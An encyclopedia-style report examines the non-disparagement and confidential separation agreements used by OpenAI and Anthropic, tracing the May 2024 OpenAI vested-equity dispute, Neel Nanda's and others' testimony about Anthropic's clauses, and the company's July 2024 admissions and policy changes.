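# Non-disparagement and separation agreements at Anthropic since the 2024 OpenAI equity dispute

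## Separation agreements and the OpenAI equity dispute of May 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that develop large AI models, have both used contracts in which people leaving the company promise not to criticise it. OpenAI's contract caused an outcry when it became public in May 2024, because the company had warned departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned if they did not sign. Weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that its own severance agreements had included a similar promise by default, though it had never tied the promise to earned equity. Such promises also affect outsiders trying to judge an AI company, who depend in part on what former employees will say, since few others outside the company have watched it test its models and respond to safety warnings.

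### What a departing employee signs

A separation agreement is a contract that a company offers to a departing employee, usually giving money in return for promises and a waiver of legal claims. The money is typically severance, which is pay the employee has not already earned. Companies mostly offer it to people they dismiss or lay off. By signing, the employee gives up the right to sue over matters such as discrimination, wrongful dismissal or an unpaid bonus. Companies will pay for this because even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. An employee who wants to keep the right to sue or to speak can decline to sign, and ordinarily loses only the severance.

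Lawyers call the waiver a general release. "Release" can also mean that the company cancels a promise the employee made to it, and the OpenAI dispute involves both kinds of release.

Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights. Employees earn it gradually, and the part they have earned is vested. They normally lose unvested equity when they leave, and they expect to. People who join startups accept lower starting salaries for the chance that their shares will become very valuable, as Business Insider explained in its coverage of the dispute, and they regard vested shares much as they regard wages already in the bank. In a clawback, a company takes back vested equity or makes it impossible to sell.

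Two promises in a separation agreement restrict what the employee may say. In a confidentiality clause, the employee promises not to reveal specified information, such as trade secrets or the terms of the agreement. In a non-disparagement clause, the employee promises not to say negative things about the company, even if they are true and not secret. Defamation law also limits what people may say about a company, but it covers only false statements and applies to everyone, with or without a contract.

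An example separates the three. Suppose a former employee writes on a blog that the company released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised, and that this was reckless. The promise is on the company's website, and the company has admitted in public that the tests finished late. The post is not defamatory, since its facts are true and "reckless" is an opinion about them. It breaks no confidentiality clause, since anyone could have looked the facts up. It does breach an ordinary non-disparagement clause, because it puts the company in a bad light, and under such a clause the truth of a statement is no excuse. (Whether a court would enforce the clause against this author is a separate matter, which depends on statute.)

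If the author knew about the late tests only from an internal email, confidentiality alone would forbid the post. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a former OpenAI employee argued that the non-disclosure agreement already covers criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause affects only criticism based on public information. Removing the clause therefore frees much less speech than one might expect.

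The parties can soften either clause with a carve-out, which is a written exception for matters such as safety concerns or reports to a government agency. They can also make the agreement mutual, so that the company and the employee each promise not to disparage the other.

### How two routine clauses make a secret one

A typical severance letter, of the kind that law firms supply to startups, has a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause. The employee agrees in the first to make no false, disparaging or derogatory statements about the company, its directors and staff, its business affairs or its finances. This covers statements to the media, industry groups, financial institutions, customers, and current or former employees. The employee agrees in the second, as a condition of receiving the severance, to keep the letter's contents and the negotiations that led to it secret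 unless the law requires disclosure or the company consents in writing.

Each clause has an ordinary business purpose. The non-disparagement clause stops a dismissed employee from publicly telling one side of a story when the company, for legal reasons, often cannot tell its own. The confidentiality clause keeps the next person to leave from demanding the same payment. But confidentiality covers everything in the letter, including the non-disparagement clause, so someone who signs both may not criticise the company or disclose that they agreed not to. This concealed non-disparagement can arise without anyone planning it, because a lawyer who fills in a standard form will produce one unless somebody asks for a carve-out.

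When people who sign a non-disparagement agreement must also keep it secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because they have no complaints or because they signed. If signers may disclose the agreement, outsiders know not to take their silence as a sign that they have no complaints.

### The Vox report and Kokotajlo's refusal

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI systems, resigned within days of each other. Outsiders wondered why former employees said so little about the company. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) offered an explanation in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which barred them from criticising the company for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who declined to sign,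 or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

Piper could name one person who had refused, Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. Kokotajlo put the value of the vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. In a LessWrong discussion opened by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was 85% or more of the family's net worth and said the reason for refusing was to remain able to criticise the company in future. Kokotajlo was still bound by a confidentiality agreement signed on joining.

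Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo lost his equity. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it, the New York Times wrote that he was prepared to forfeit it, and OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. The dates may reconcile these accounts, because OpenAI's contracts gave people sixty days after leaving to sign, and when the story broke, that period had not ended for someone who left in April. Kokotajlo had apparently given up the equity before OpenAI had to decide whether to cancel it. A later commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that the company gave the units back.

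OpenAI first replied after publication, when a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

In a post on X on 18 May, quoted at length in India TV's *OpenAI never clawed back any employee's vested equity* (2024), chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He called the matter one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He wrote that he had not known about the provision, that the team had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed. The offer relied on former employees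 to come forward, although they had promised never to discuss the agreement.

### What the leaked documents contained

On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. It reproduced the most important ones, so readers can trace the mechanism from one contract to the next.

The dispute concerned equity that OpenAI staff held as units in a holding company called Aestas. They could sell these units only at tender offers, occasional sales that OpenAI organised or approved. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated 10 April 2023, governed the units. A quarter of a member's units vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. Under Section 7.5(c), the company would reduce a departing member's units to zero unless the member signed, within sixty days, a general release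 of claims "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

Section 7.5(c) describes a waiver of legal claims and does not mention criticism, so a new employee who read it carefully could reasonably have expected to sign only a waiver on leaving. However, OpenAI wrote the document that departing employees were asked to sign, and it included much more than a waiver.

OpenAI (2024) sent people who resigned a letter and a contract headed "General Release". In the letter, the company repeated that anyone with vested units must sign within sixty days to keep them. Under paragraph 1 of the contract, the employee received only the vested units in exchange for signing. Unlike ordinary severance, these were something the employee had already earned.

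Several paragraphs then worked together:

- In paragraph 14 the employee agreed to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation.
- In paragraph 10 the employee agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
- Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity, together with damages and legal fees.

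Paragraph 14 has no end date, which is why Piper could describe the ban as lifelong. Since the drafters listed "disparaging" and "derogatory" separately from "defamatory" and "libelous", the natural reading is that they meant to cover true statements too. One signer, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, recalled having assumed that it could not apply to reasonable, factual criticism, and had since heard from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The lawyers may well be right, but a former employee who wanted to test this would have risked a large part of their wealth in private arbitration, where the loser paid the winner's costs.

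OpenAI's separation agreements included exceptions that allowed signers to file charges with government agencies and take part in their investigations, to exercise rights under federal labour law that no contract can remove, and to disclose sexual harassment or abuse unless they were themselves the accused. No exception covered telling the public about a safety concern.

The correspondence in the second Vox report showed how the company obtained signatures. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the equity contract allowed sixty. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative answered that the company required a signature within seven days. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and assured that this was true for everyone. Most people signed. When one employee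 declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers that threatened exclusion from future tender offers without a signature. Never being able to sell is little better for an owner than having the units cancelled, yet OpenAI could still accurately say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

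The documents also bear on Altman's claim that he had not known. As chief executive, he had signed the Aestas agreement, which contained the sixty-day condition. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter, and Vox found the signature of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, on the General Release. Altman may have signed the long Aestas agreement without reading section 7.5(c), so his statement could be literally true. Kwon is less likely to have missed the condition in the exit letter, which is short and states it in one plain sentence. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his responsibility.

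### The reversal and its exception

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. That evening OpenAI gave Vox a fuller statement, saying it would never take away vested equity, whether or not people had signed the agreements. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and release former employees from those they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

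OpenAI sent messages to former staff on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which implies that some remained under the obligation. The exception for mutual agreements makes commercial sense, since a company that released the employee would still be bound by its own promise not to disparage them. It also meant that OpenAI did not release the people who had negotiated individual terms, who were probably senior. The company did not publish their number or names.

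The wording of the messages also varied in ways that matter legally. Former employees compared theirs in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One had received a message in which OpenAI stated that it "is releasing you" from any non-disparagement provision. Another quoted a message in which the company stated only that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which leaves the clause in the contract and the signer relying on the company not to change its mind. Even the releases may not have been valid, because paragraph 19 of the General Release allowed amendments only in a writing signed by both sides, and these were emails from OpenAI alone.

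A former employee who had left in 2017, before OpenAI staff held equity, wanted to say publicly that the company had released them from the non-disparagement clause. But they still had a duty not to reveal the agreement, and announcing the release would have revealed it. They wrote to OpenAI for permission and spoke publicly only after receiving it. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason, so a lack of public announcements was weak evidence that OpenAI had left people out of the releases.

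OpenAI's control over equity sales changed least. When Vox asked whether the company would exclude former staff from tender offers, a spokesperson replied that they had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. Piper noted that OpenAI had made no commitment about people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. Holders still worry about equity they cannot freely sell, even when nobody makes a threat. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) of "stressing" over locked-up vested equity that made up a huge share of his net worth.

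In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter. According to the NZ Herald, they asked for an end to non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI and other AI companies, and for a culture in which staff could criticise their employers openly. One current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed.

The letter turned a dispute about one company into a question for the whole industry, and OpenAI's documents suggest three things to find out about any other firm: whom it asks to sign, what it offers in return, and whether signers may say that they have signed. OpenAI asked both people who had resigned and people it had dismissed, whereas severance agreements usually cover only people the company has let go. The offer matters because someone offered two months' pay is freer to refuse than someone who would lose most of their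 family's savings. If signers may not disclose the agreement, the people best placed to answer the first two questions have promised not to, and outsiders must wait for a leak, an admission by the company, or a signer willing to break the promise.

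## Testimony from people who signed or saw Anthropic's agreements

Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's separation papers have not leaked. Outsiders know about them from the company's statements and from a handful of people, most of whom wrote on LessWrong in the summer of 2024.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, raised the matter around the start of July, about six weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident, based on private information he could not share, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret, as OpenAI had. He said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity,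 but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

Habryka's claim was narrower than many readers first thought. After an Anthropic employee read the original wording as a statement about all staff, Habryka added "at least some" and confirmed that he meant at least one person. When another reader asked how many times he thought Anthropic had done this, he declined to answer because a number would reveal too much about his sources. For the same reason, he used "employee" for both current and former staff and would not say whether a contract had barred his informant from telling him.

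Habryka seems to have read at least one agreement himself. In an exchange that LessWrong collects under the title *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. Habryka objected that the agreements put to at least one employee very clearly forbade any mention of the clause, and said he had found no ambiguity in those he had seen. The plural suggests he saw more than one document, but he may have used it loosely.

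### The clauses Nanda signed

Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies how AI models work internally, described his own agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the same forum. He wrote that he had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022. He signed a separation agreement with a concealed non-disparagement clause and received a cash payment, but did not say how much. He had no equity that the company could threaten to take away, and it did not threaten to take back anything it had already paid him.

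When a reader asked for the terms, Nanda published most of the wording of both clauses. In the non-disparagement clause, each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark about the other party", or about its directors, officers or employees. Because of the word "or", a disparaging remark would breach the clause even if it was true. The clause still allowed Nanda to make a protected disclosure under Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, Britain's whistleblowing law. He could also report a crime to the police or a regulatory breach to a regulator, and take part in any resulting investigation. None of these exceptions plainly covers an article or interview in which a former employee criticises the company's approach to safety.

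The confidentiality clause bound both sides to keep secret "the terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances that had led to Nanda's departure. This was stricter than the typical startup letter, which omits the word "existence", so its signers might argue that they can admit to having signed something. Nanda could not argue this, and he told McCandlish that his agreement had been very explicit on the point and that he saw no way of misinterpreting it.

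Anthropic handled the signing far more considerately than OpenAI did in the cases Vox reported. It paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to Nanda and negotiate for him. He used a lawyer the company recommended, but it was willing to pay for one he chose himself. The lawyer obtained several changes, including two exceptions to the confidentiality clause, which Nanda has kept private and thinks make no real difference. He did not ask to change the concealed non-disparagement clause. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered walking away without the money, though he was unsure what he would do given the choice again. He gave up the right to criticise the company without much thought, even though he had legal advice and no savings at risk.

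Nanda is a credible witness on the wording, partly because he likes the company. He described himself as broadly a fan, had recommended that friends take safety jobs there, and said he would seriously consider going back. He had no obvious reason to invent a clause that embarrassed Anthropic, and the company could have checked his quotations against its own copy. McCandlish did not dispute the quotations, and wrote that the company was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Nanda's goodwill might, however, bias his judgement that Anthropic had not behaved badly.

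Nanda's agreement may not be typical. It calls him "the Consultant" and its exceptions rely on a British statute, so Anthropic's American employees probably signed something worded differently. Habryka mentioned a promise to say nothing that might hurt the company's business, but Nanda's clause has no such wording. Habryka may have been paraphrasing freely or describing another document.

After the discussion began, Anthropic released Nanda from both clauses at his request. OpenAI's policy made an exception for mutual agreements, so a person with Nanda's contract would have remained bound under it.

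### People whom Anthropic did not ask

Habryka's post also drew replies from people who had never seen such an agreement. One was Ivan Vendrov, who left Anthropic in June 2023 and published a memoir about the company in 2026. He first wrote that he was not under any such agreement. A reader pointed out that the same was true of Daniel Kokotajlo, who was free of OpenAI's agreement only because he had refused to sign it. Vendrov then confirmed that Anthropic had not offered him an agreement or any incentive to sign one.

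Vendrov's case shows that Anthropic did not ask everyone who left to sign such an agreement, but it doesn't explain why he wasn't asked. Another commenter presumed that he had resigned and was therefore not offered severance. This would fit ordinary practice, but Vendrov did not say so in the exchange.

Two current employees also replied. One said they had read their contract carefully before signing it, reread it a few days before commenting, and found nothing like what Habryka described. The other said they were under no such agreement, had never been offered one, and would refuse to sign a non-disparagement or confidentiality agreement whose existence they had to keep secret.

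These replies are credible evidence about employment contracts, but they provide little evidence about separation agreements, which employees can't read until the company writes them, when the employee is about to leave. One commenter made the same point about OpenAI, saying that its current staff would not yet have signed the General Release and might not have known about it.

An OpenAI employee could at least have found a hint of the non-disparagement clause before leaving, because their equity agreement required them to sign a release on departure. Anthropic never tied its clauses to vested equity, so it had no need to mention them in advance. Its employees could have read everything they signed on joining without learning what a severance letter would contain. The main exception would be staff outside the United States, who could have checked their own employment contracts, since Anthropic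 has acknowledged that some of its non-US contracts included non-disparagement terms.

### A request that Anthropic reportedly refused

The July 2024 discussion did not settle whether anyone at Anthropic had chosen to use these clauses or had merely failed to delete them from a lawyer's standard form. In a reply to McCandlish, the LessWrong user kave said the practice would be somewhat less bad if a lawyer had put the clauses into a first draft unprompted and no employee had ever objected. Kave would think it much worse if a departing employee had asked the company to drop the clause and its leaders had decided to keep it.

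In a late 2025 essay about Anthropic, Mikhail Samin wrote that at least one employee had tried to push back on the non-disparagement agreement and that the company had rejected the request. He did not name the employee or say how he knew. In a general note about the essay's unpublished information, he wrote that he was protecting his sources, was confident they were familiar with the facts, and had reviewed supporting documents in some cases. He did not say whether this was one of those cases.

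Samin wrote the essay to persuade readers that Anthropic is untrustworthy, and he urged its staff to consider giving up work on making AI more capable. He was therefore likely to include a damaging report without looking hard for an innocent explanation. That is a reason to be cautious about how he presents the episode, but not a reason to think he made it up. He also correctly reported the related facts that can be checked, such as Nanda's statement that his agreement explicitly forbade him to mention the agreement.

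Samin's report is also compatible with Nanda's account, because Anthropic was willing to negotiate with Nanda but he never asked it to remove this clause. We therefore can't tell from his experience how the company would have answered. If Samin is right, someone at Anthropic considered an objection to the clause and decided to keep it, so the use of a standard form would not fully explain why the clause was there in that case. But Samin did not say who refused, or when. A junior lawyer who declined to depart from a template in 2022 would reflect on the company differently from a founder who insisted on the clause after the OpenAI scandal. Samin also did not say whether the employee signed anyway, or whether they had objected to the promise not to criticise, to the secrecy, or to both.

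### How widespread the practice was

Nanda's account establishes that Anthropic used concealed non-disparagement agreements and that at least one of them was explicit about the concealment. The company very probably offered them to at least two people. Nanda did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind, and he cannot be the employee in Samin's report, because that employee objected to the clause and Nanda did not. Habryka and Samin may have been describing the same person, however, so the three accounts may cover only two people.

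The best guide to an upper limit is Anthropic's admission that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements. Most people who accepted severance before June 2024 therefore presumably agreed to such terms. They probably numbered in the tens at most, because Anthropic was then about three years old with hundreds of employees, and fast-growing companies dismiss relatively few people. No published count supports this estimate, and it excludes staff abroad who had such terms in their employment contracts. Some severance agreements may also have been less explicit about secrecy than Nanda's.

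Habryka called the financial incentive significant and Nanda mentioned a cash payment, but neither gave a figure. A startup founder who joined the discussion said severance is usually a few weeks' or months' salary, but that describes startups in general and may be wrong for a company that pays as well as Anthropic.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic asked people who resigned to sign. Vendrov's case suggests that it did not do so routinely. Nanda wrote only that he "left", and his agreement refers to the "termination" of his engagement, a term lawyers use whichever side ends a contract, so neither word shows whether he resigned. A user called aysja asked McCandlish whether all departing employees had to sign or only some, and what decided it, but he did not answer in his published replies.

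No complete agreement appears to be public. Anthropic's plan to sell shares on the stock market might have made one public, because American companies must publish many of their important contracts before they do so. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits filed with it. Fourteen are material contracts, on subjects including severance, equity plans, directors' pay and office leases, but Rijo mentions no separation agreement with an individual employee. This is not surprising, since the disclosure rules mainly cover major contracts and what directors and senior executives receive. A severance document that was current in 2026 would also not show what people had signed in 2022 or 2023.

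Few documents are available, and the usual alternative of asking former staff and counting their answers is unreliable when agreements are concealed, because only people who haven't signed one are free to answer. Suppose that 100 people have left a company and that one in ten of those who are free to answer will reply to a public question. If none of the 100 signed a concealed agreement, ten people will say they were never asked to sign one. If twenty signed, eight people will say the same. A reader could not tell the two cases apart and would conclude in both that the practice did not exist.

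Indirect channels add little. Many LessWrong readers anonymously marked that they agreed with Habryka's comment. One user wondered whether some of them had direct knowledge, but the votes don't show who had signed an agreement and who merely found the claim plausible. An intermediary such as Habryka can speak for a signer only vaguely, because so few people had left Anthropic by 2024 that a date, a country or a sum of money might have identified one of them. Nanda's confidentiality clause also bound both sides, so Anthropic could not have named him as a signer without breaching it.

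Anthropic has since told signers that they may disclose their agreements, which removes the legal obstacle. They may still prefer to say nothing, because companies mostly pay severance to people they have let go, and disclosing a severance agreement could lead readers to conclude that the signer lost their job.

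## What Anthropic admitted and changed in July 2024

Anthropic used a comment on LessWrong to give signers permission to disclose their agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish posted it in reply to Habryka from a new, unverified account. On 4 July another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on X that the comment was the company's official position. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the comment in full in *AI #72*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI. That comment and a shorter follow-up contain most of what Anthropic has said publicly about the agreements it used before June 2024.

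### What McCandlish claimed

McCandlish began by writing that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, and that nobody had ever risked losing such equity by criticising the company. This is the best supported of his claims, since even Habryka knew of no such case and nobody appears to have reported one since Anthropic lifted the secrecy. The claim covers only equity that people had already earned, so Anthropic could have added some unvested shares to a severance offer without contradicting it, though that would have been ordinary severance in the form of shares.

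McCandlish then admitted that the company had "historically included standard non-disparagement terms by default" in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. But he called these "narrow cases". Habryka objected that a clause in every severance agreement sounded like the opposite of narrow, but conceded that the description was much more accurate after another commenter reminded him that not everyone who leaves is offered severance.

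The employment contracts drew less attention, though they may be the more troubling part of the admission. Habryka wrote that it would have been very weird to ask for a non-disparagement promise at the start of a job and that not even OpenAI had done so. He seems to have overlooked that McCandlish had just described employment contracts with that promise. New employees have not yet seen the company from the inside, so they cannot know what they will later want to say about it. To avoid the promise, they must bargain with a new employer or turn down the job. McCandlish did not name the countries or say how many people had signed.

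McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had been reviewing its standard agreements since 1 June to remove these terms. The work was unfinished, and he gave no completion date. Removing a clause from a template does not release people who have already signed it, including any current employee abroad who accepted the clause on joining. McCandlish said only that "routine use" of such agreements conflicted with Anthropic's mission, which does not rule them out in unusual cases. The company later added a commitment on the subject to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

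McCandlish first wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so. In the follow-up he wrote that everyone was "now free to talk about having signed", even if a non-disclosure clause had previously prevented it. Contracts like Nanda's had prevented it. Neither statement plainly allows signers to reveal how much they received or why they left, which Nanda's confidentiality clause also protected.

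### Non-enforcement and release

Finally, McCandlish promised that if past signers want to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic, the company will welcome the feedback and "will not enforce the non-disparagement agreement". Signers can reasonably take this to include public criticism, since a promise that covered only private messages would be nearly worthless, although "feedback" suggests a message to the company more than an interview with a newspaper.

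Nanda asked whether this meant Anthropic would enforce existing agreements on everything except safety. He found the position surprising. He wrote that if the company thought it wrong to ask future employees for this promise, it should surely want to release past employees from it too. McCandlish did not respond to either point in his follow-up.

Read literally, the promise is as narrow as Nanda feared. It protects a former employee who criticises how Anthropic tested a model, but probably not one who criticises how it treated its contractors. Criticism of how it lobbied on an AI bill is protected only if lobbying about AI safety law counts as "safety at Anthropic", and McCandlish named nobody independent to decide such cases. Zvi thought it reasonably normal for a business to ask people it had fired to sign in return for severance, provided that they could disclose the agreement and that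 safety was exempt. But he warned that Anthropic, if angry enough, might deny that a criticism was about safety. A cautious signer would therefore avoid doubtful subjects, and might keep quiet about things that the company would never have taken to court.

Anthropic gave Nanda himself a much broader release that was not limited to safety, so he can also criticise its products, hiring or chief executive. Signers without a release must trust Anthropic, including any future management, to stand by a comment on a forum.

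Nanda called his release a good sign and wrote that the company's position on other employees remained unclear. In the follow-up, McCandlish invited signers with concerns to email the human resources department. Others may well have obtained full releases this way, but he did not promise them, and Anthropic has not published a count. Signers must also make the first approach to a company that may have dismissed them, and doing so hints that they would like to criticise it. OpenAI had contacted its former staff itself, although its messages had defects.

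McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic would "of course continue to honor" its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. He was apparently reassuring signers that the company would still not disparage them or reveal what it had promised to keep secret. He did not say that people who had signed mutual agreements would remain bound by them, and Anthropic released Nanda from one.

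### The dispute over "unclear"

In his first comment, McCandlish added that the company regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. Habryka wrote that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie", though he put a question mark after it. Nanda, whose own agreement had been explicit on this point, wrote that he would not be very surprised if McCandlish simply had not known about it.

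McCandlish's follow-up made clear who could now speak. He wrote only that the company was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement in the past. Habryka replied that this did not answer his question and asked for plain confirmation on the record that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign one. McCandlish's published comments do not include a reply.

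One reader told Habryka that he had already won, and that "unclear" was acceptable for a spokesperson to use. The writer of another comment, apparently Habryka responding, offered to bet on how a random reader would understand the sentence. By then the writer had softened the accusation, and guessed that McCandlish had been genuinely confused.

The sentence was misleading because McCandlish apologised for the unclear agreements without mentioning explicit ones, which would naturally lead readers to conclude that there were none. It may still be literally true, if some of Anthropic's agreements resembled the typical startup letter more than Nanda's.

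It is harder to judge whether McCandlish meant to mislead. Nanda had left two years earlier after only six months, and McCandlish, though a co-founder, may not have seen his exit papers. But that would not explain the company's choice of words. McCandlish said Anthropic had been reviewing its standard agreements for a month, and whoever reviewed them presumably read the confidentiality clauses. Clark then endorsed the comment on the company's behalf. After Habryka objected, McCandlish could have checked briefly with the lawyers and written that some agreements had been explicit. He neither confirmed nor denied it, as companies often do when they know an accusation is accurate and would prefer not to repeat it.

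### Questions without a public answer

McCandlish did not make clear in his two comments how many people had signed, whether Anthropic asked people who resigned to sign, or how much it had paid. He also did not say whether the company would amend employment contracts that staff abroad had already signed, or enforce the clause against criticism unrelated to safety. No later answers to any of these questions appear to be public, although commenters asked him several of them directly. Samin still relied on the July 2024 exchange when he assembled his case against Anthropic in late 2025. His one new detail, the request that Anthropic reportedly refused, did not come from the company.

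Outsiders did learn more about the anonymous reporting line that McCandlish had cited as a way for any employee to raise "issues like this" without fear of retaliation. A reader asked who handled the complaints and what happened when only a few people could have made a particular report. A commenter familiar with the system looked up the procedure and described it. An internal link leads to a two-page policy and then to a third-party website, which people can still reach after leaving the company. The site gives the person reporting a random password so they can return to exchange messages. By default, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then McCandlish. Someone who did not trust him could go to the board of directors, where Daniela Amodei was responsible. Another commenter wanted a board member other than Daniela or Dario Amodei, the siblings who lead the company, and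 the first commenter promised to suggest it. The first commenter knew of no protection for reports that only one person could have made, beyond the company's promise not to retaliate.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the anonymous line as one of three channels for employees, alongside an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the company was also set to publish its whistleblowing policy. These protections are useful for reporting problems to Anthropic, but they don't help someone whom a non-disparagement clause stops from telling anyone else. The anonymous line was also for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee in 2023 would have had trouble using it to object to the wording of a severance letter.

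### How far boilerplate excuses the clauses

McCandlish was right to call the terms standard. Shen (2024), an attorney who opposes non-disparagement clauses, wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that separation agreements had routinely included them for years. Fortune (2023) described them as a staple of severance contracts. The startup founder in the LessWrong discussion had received two templates, one from an investor's human resources team and one from a law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause. The founder also asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which estimated that 70–80% of startups used non-disparagement clauses and 80–90% used confidentiality clauses. Claude's figures are guesses rather than survey results, but the human sources agree that the practice was common.

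The founder concluded from this that the clauses were usually not malicious, and that people shouldn't read much into Anthropic's use of them, since few had thought about the issue until very recently. The first conclusion is fair, but the second is doubtful. Fortune's March 2023 article was about an American labour board decision against such clauses, and Shen was arguing against them a month before the OpenAI story broke. By then, Anthropic's lawyers, at least, had reason to know that the terms were controversial.

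Critics mostly didn't dispute that the terms were common, but they thought Anthropic had claimed to be better than the norm. Habryka wrote that the practice was especially bad in a company that "bills itself on being held accountable by its employees". Employees can hardly hold the company accountable if it pays them to keep their criticisms to themselves when they leave. Kave thought the matter would be less serious if a lawyer had drafted the terms unprompted, but still expected Anthropic to look for such mistakes before others found them. Kave was unsure, though, how much perfection to demand. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, wrote that he would not use non-disparagement if he ran Anthropic.

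McCandlish partly agreed, writing that standard corporate practice was not good enough when the stakes were so high. As evidence of good faith, he gave two examples of standard practices that Anthropic had adapted to its mission. It had replaced ordinary shareholder governance with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, and had added the Responsible Scaling Policy to ordinary risk management. These examples also count against him, because they show that Anthropic was willing to change standard practices on subjects it considered important, and it had evidently not considered the speech of departing employees one of them.

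One commenter accepted that a company might reasonably pay a dismissed employee not to complain about the dismissal, but pointed out that a much narrower contract would be enough. It would let the signer disclose that they had been paid not to complain about being fired, and still criticise the company years later using public information. If Nanda's agreement is typical, Anthropic's default terms were broader than this purpose required.

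The broad version seems to work for employers. In another online discussion, someone at Wave, which makes severance conditional on similar terms, thought the terms had prevented unfair criticism in a few cases. That may be true, but the employer was judging for itself what was unfair, and outsiders cannot check because nobody published the criticism.

### The delay in disclosure

By McCandlish's account, Anthropic began revising its agreements on 1 June, about two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI. The company disclosed nothing publicly for about another month, then moved quickly. *AI #71* (Zvi, 2024), which reached LessWrong readers on 5 July, included Habryka's accusation but not the company's reply.

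A commenter asked McCandlish why disclosure had taken so long, arguing that it should have come when the OpenAI news broke, not after Habryka had pieced the story together and built up pressure. Samin later made the stronger claim that Anthropic corrected course only when its practice became publicly known.

If McCandlish's date is right, Samin's version is too harsh, because the company had begun to change its templates before anyone exposed it. Only Anthropic's word supports the date, as no template from before or after the change appears to be public. But giving a false date would have been a foolish risk, because the company's own lawyers and human resources staff could have recognized it as false.

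Revising the templates changed nothing for people who had already signed. Nanda thanked McCandlish for "this update", which suggests that nobody from Anthropic had written to him in June about the policy change. He and any others with similar contracts apparently remained bound to secrecy for weeks after the company began removing the terms from its forms.

The startup founder defended the pace by arguing that legal work takes time and that Anthropic's problem was much smaller than OpenAI's. This is a good explanation for the delay in changing the templates, especially if they differed from country to country, but a poor one for the delay in lifting secrecy, which Anthropic did in July with a single sentence. The company also had an obvious opportunity to speak in June, when Kokotajlo and others published their open letter asking AI companies to end non-disparagement agreements. It may have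 intended to announce the changes once they were complete, but McCandlish did not say so.

### The price of refusing to sign

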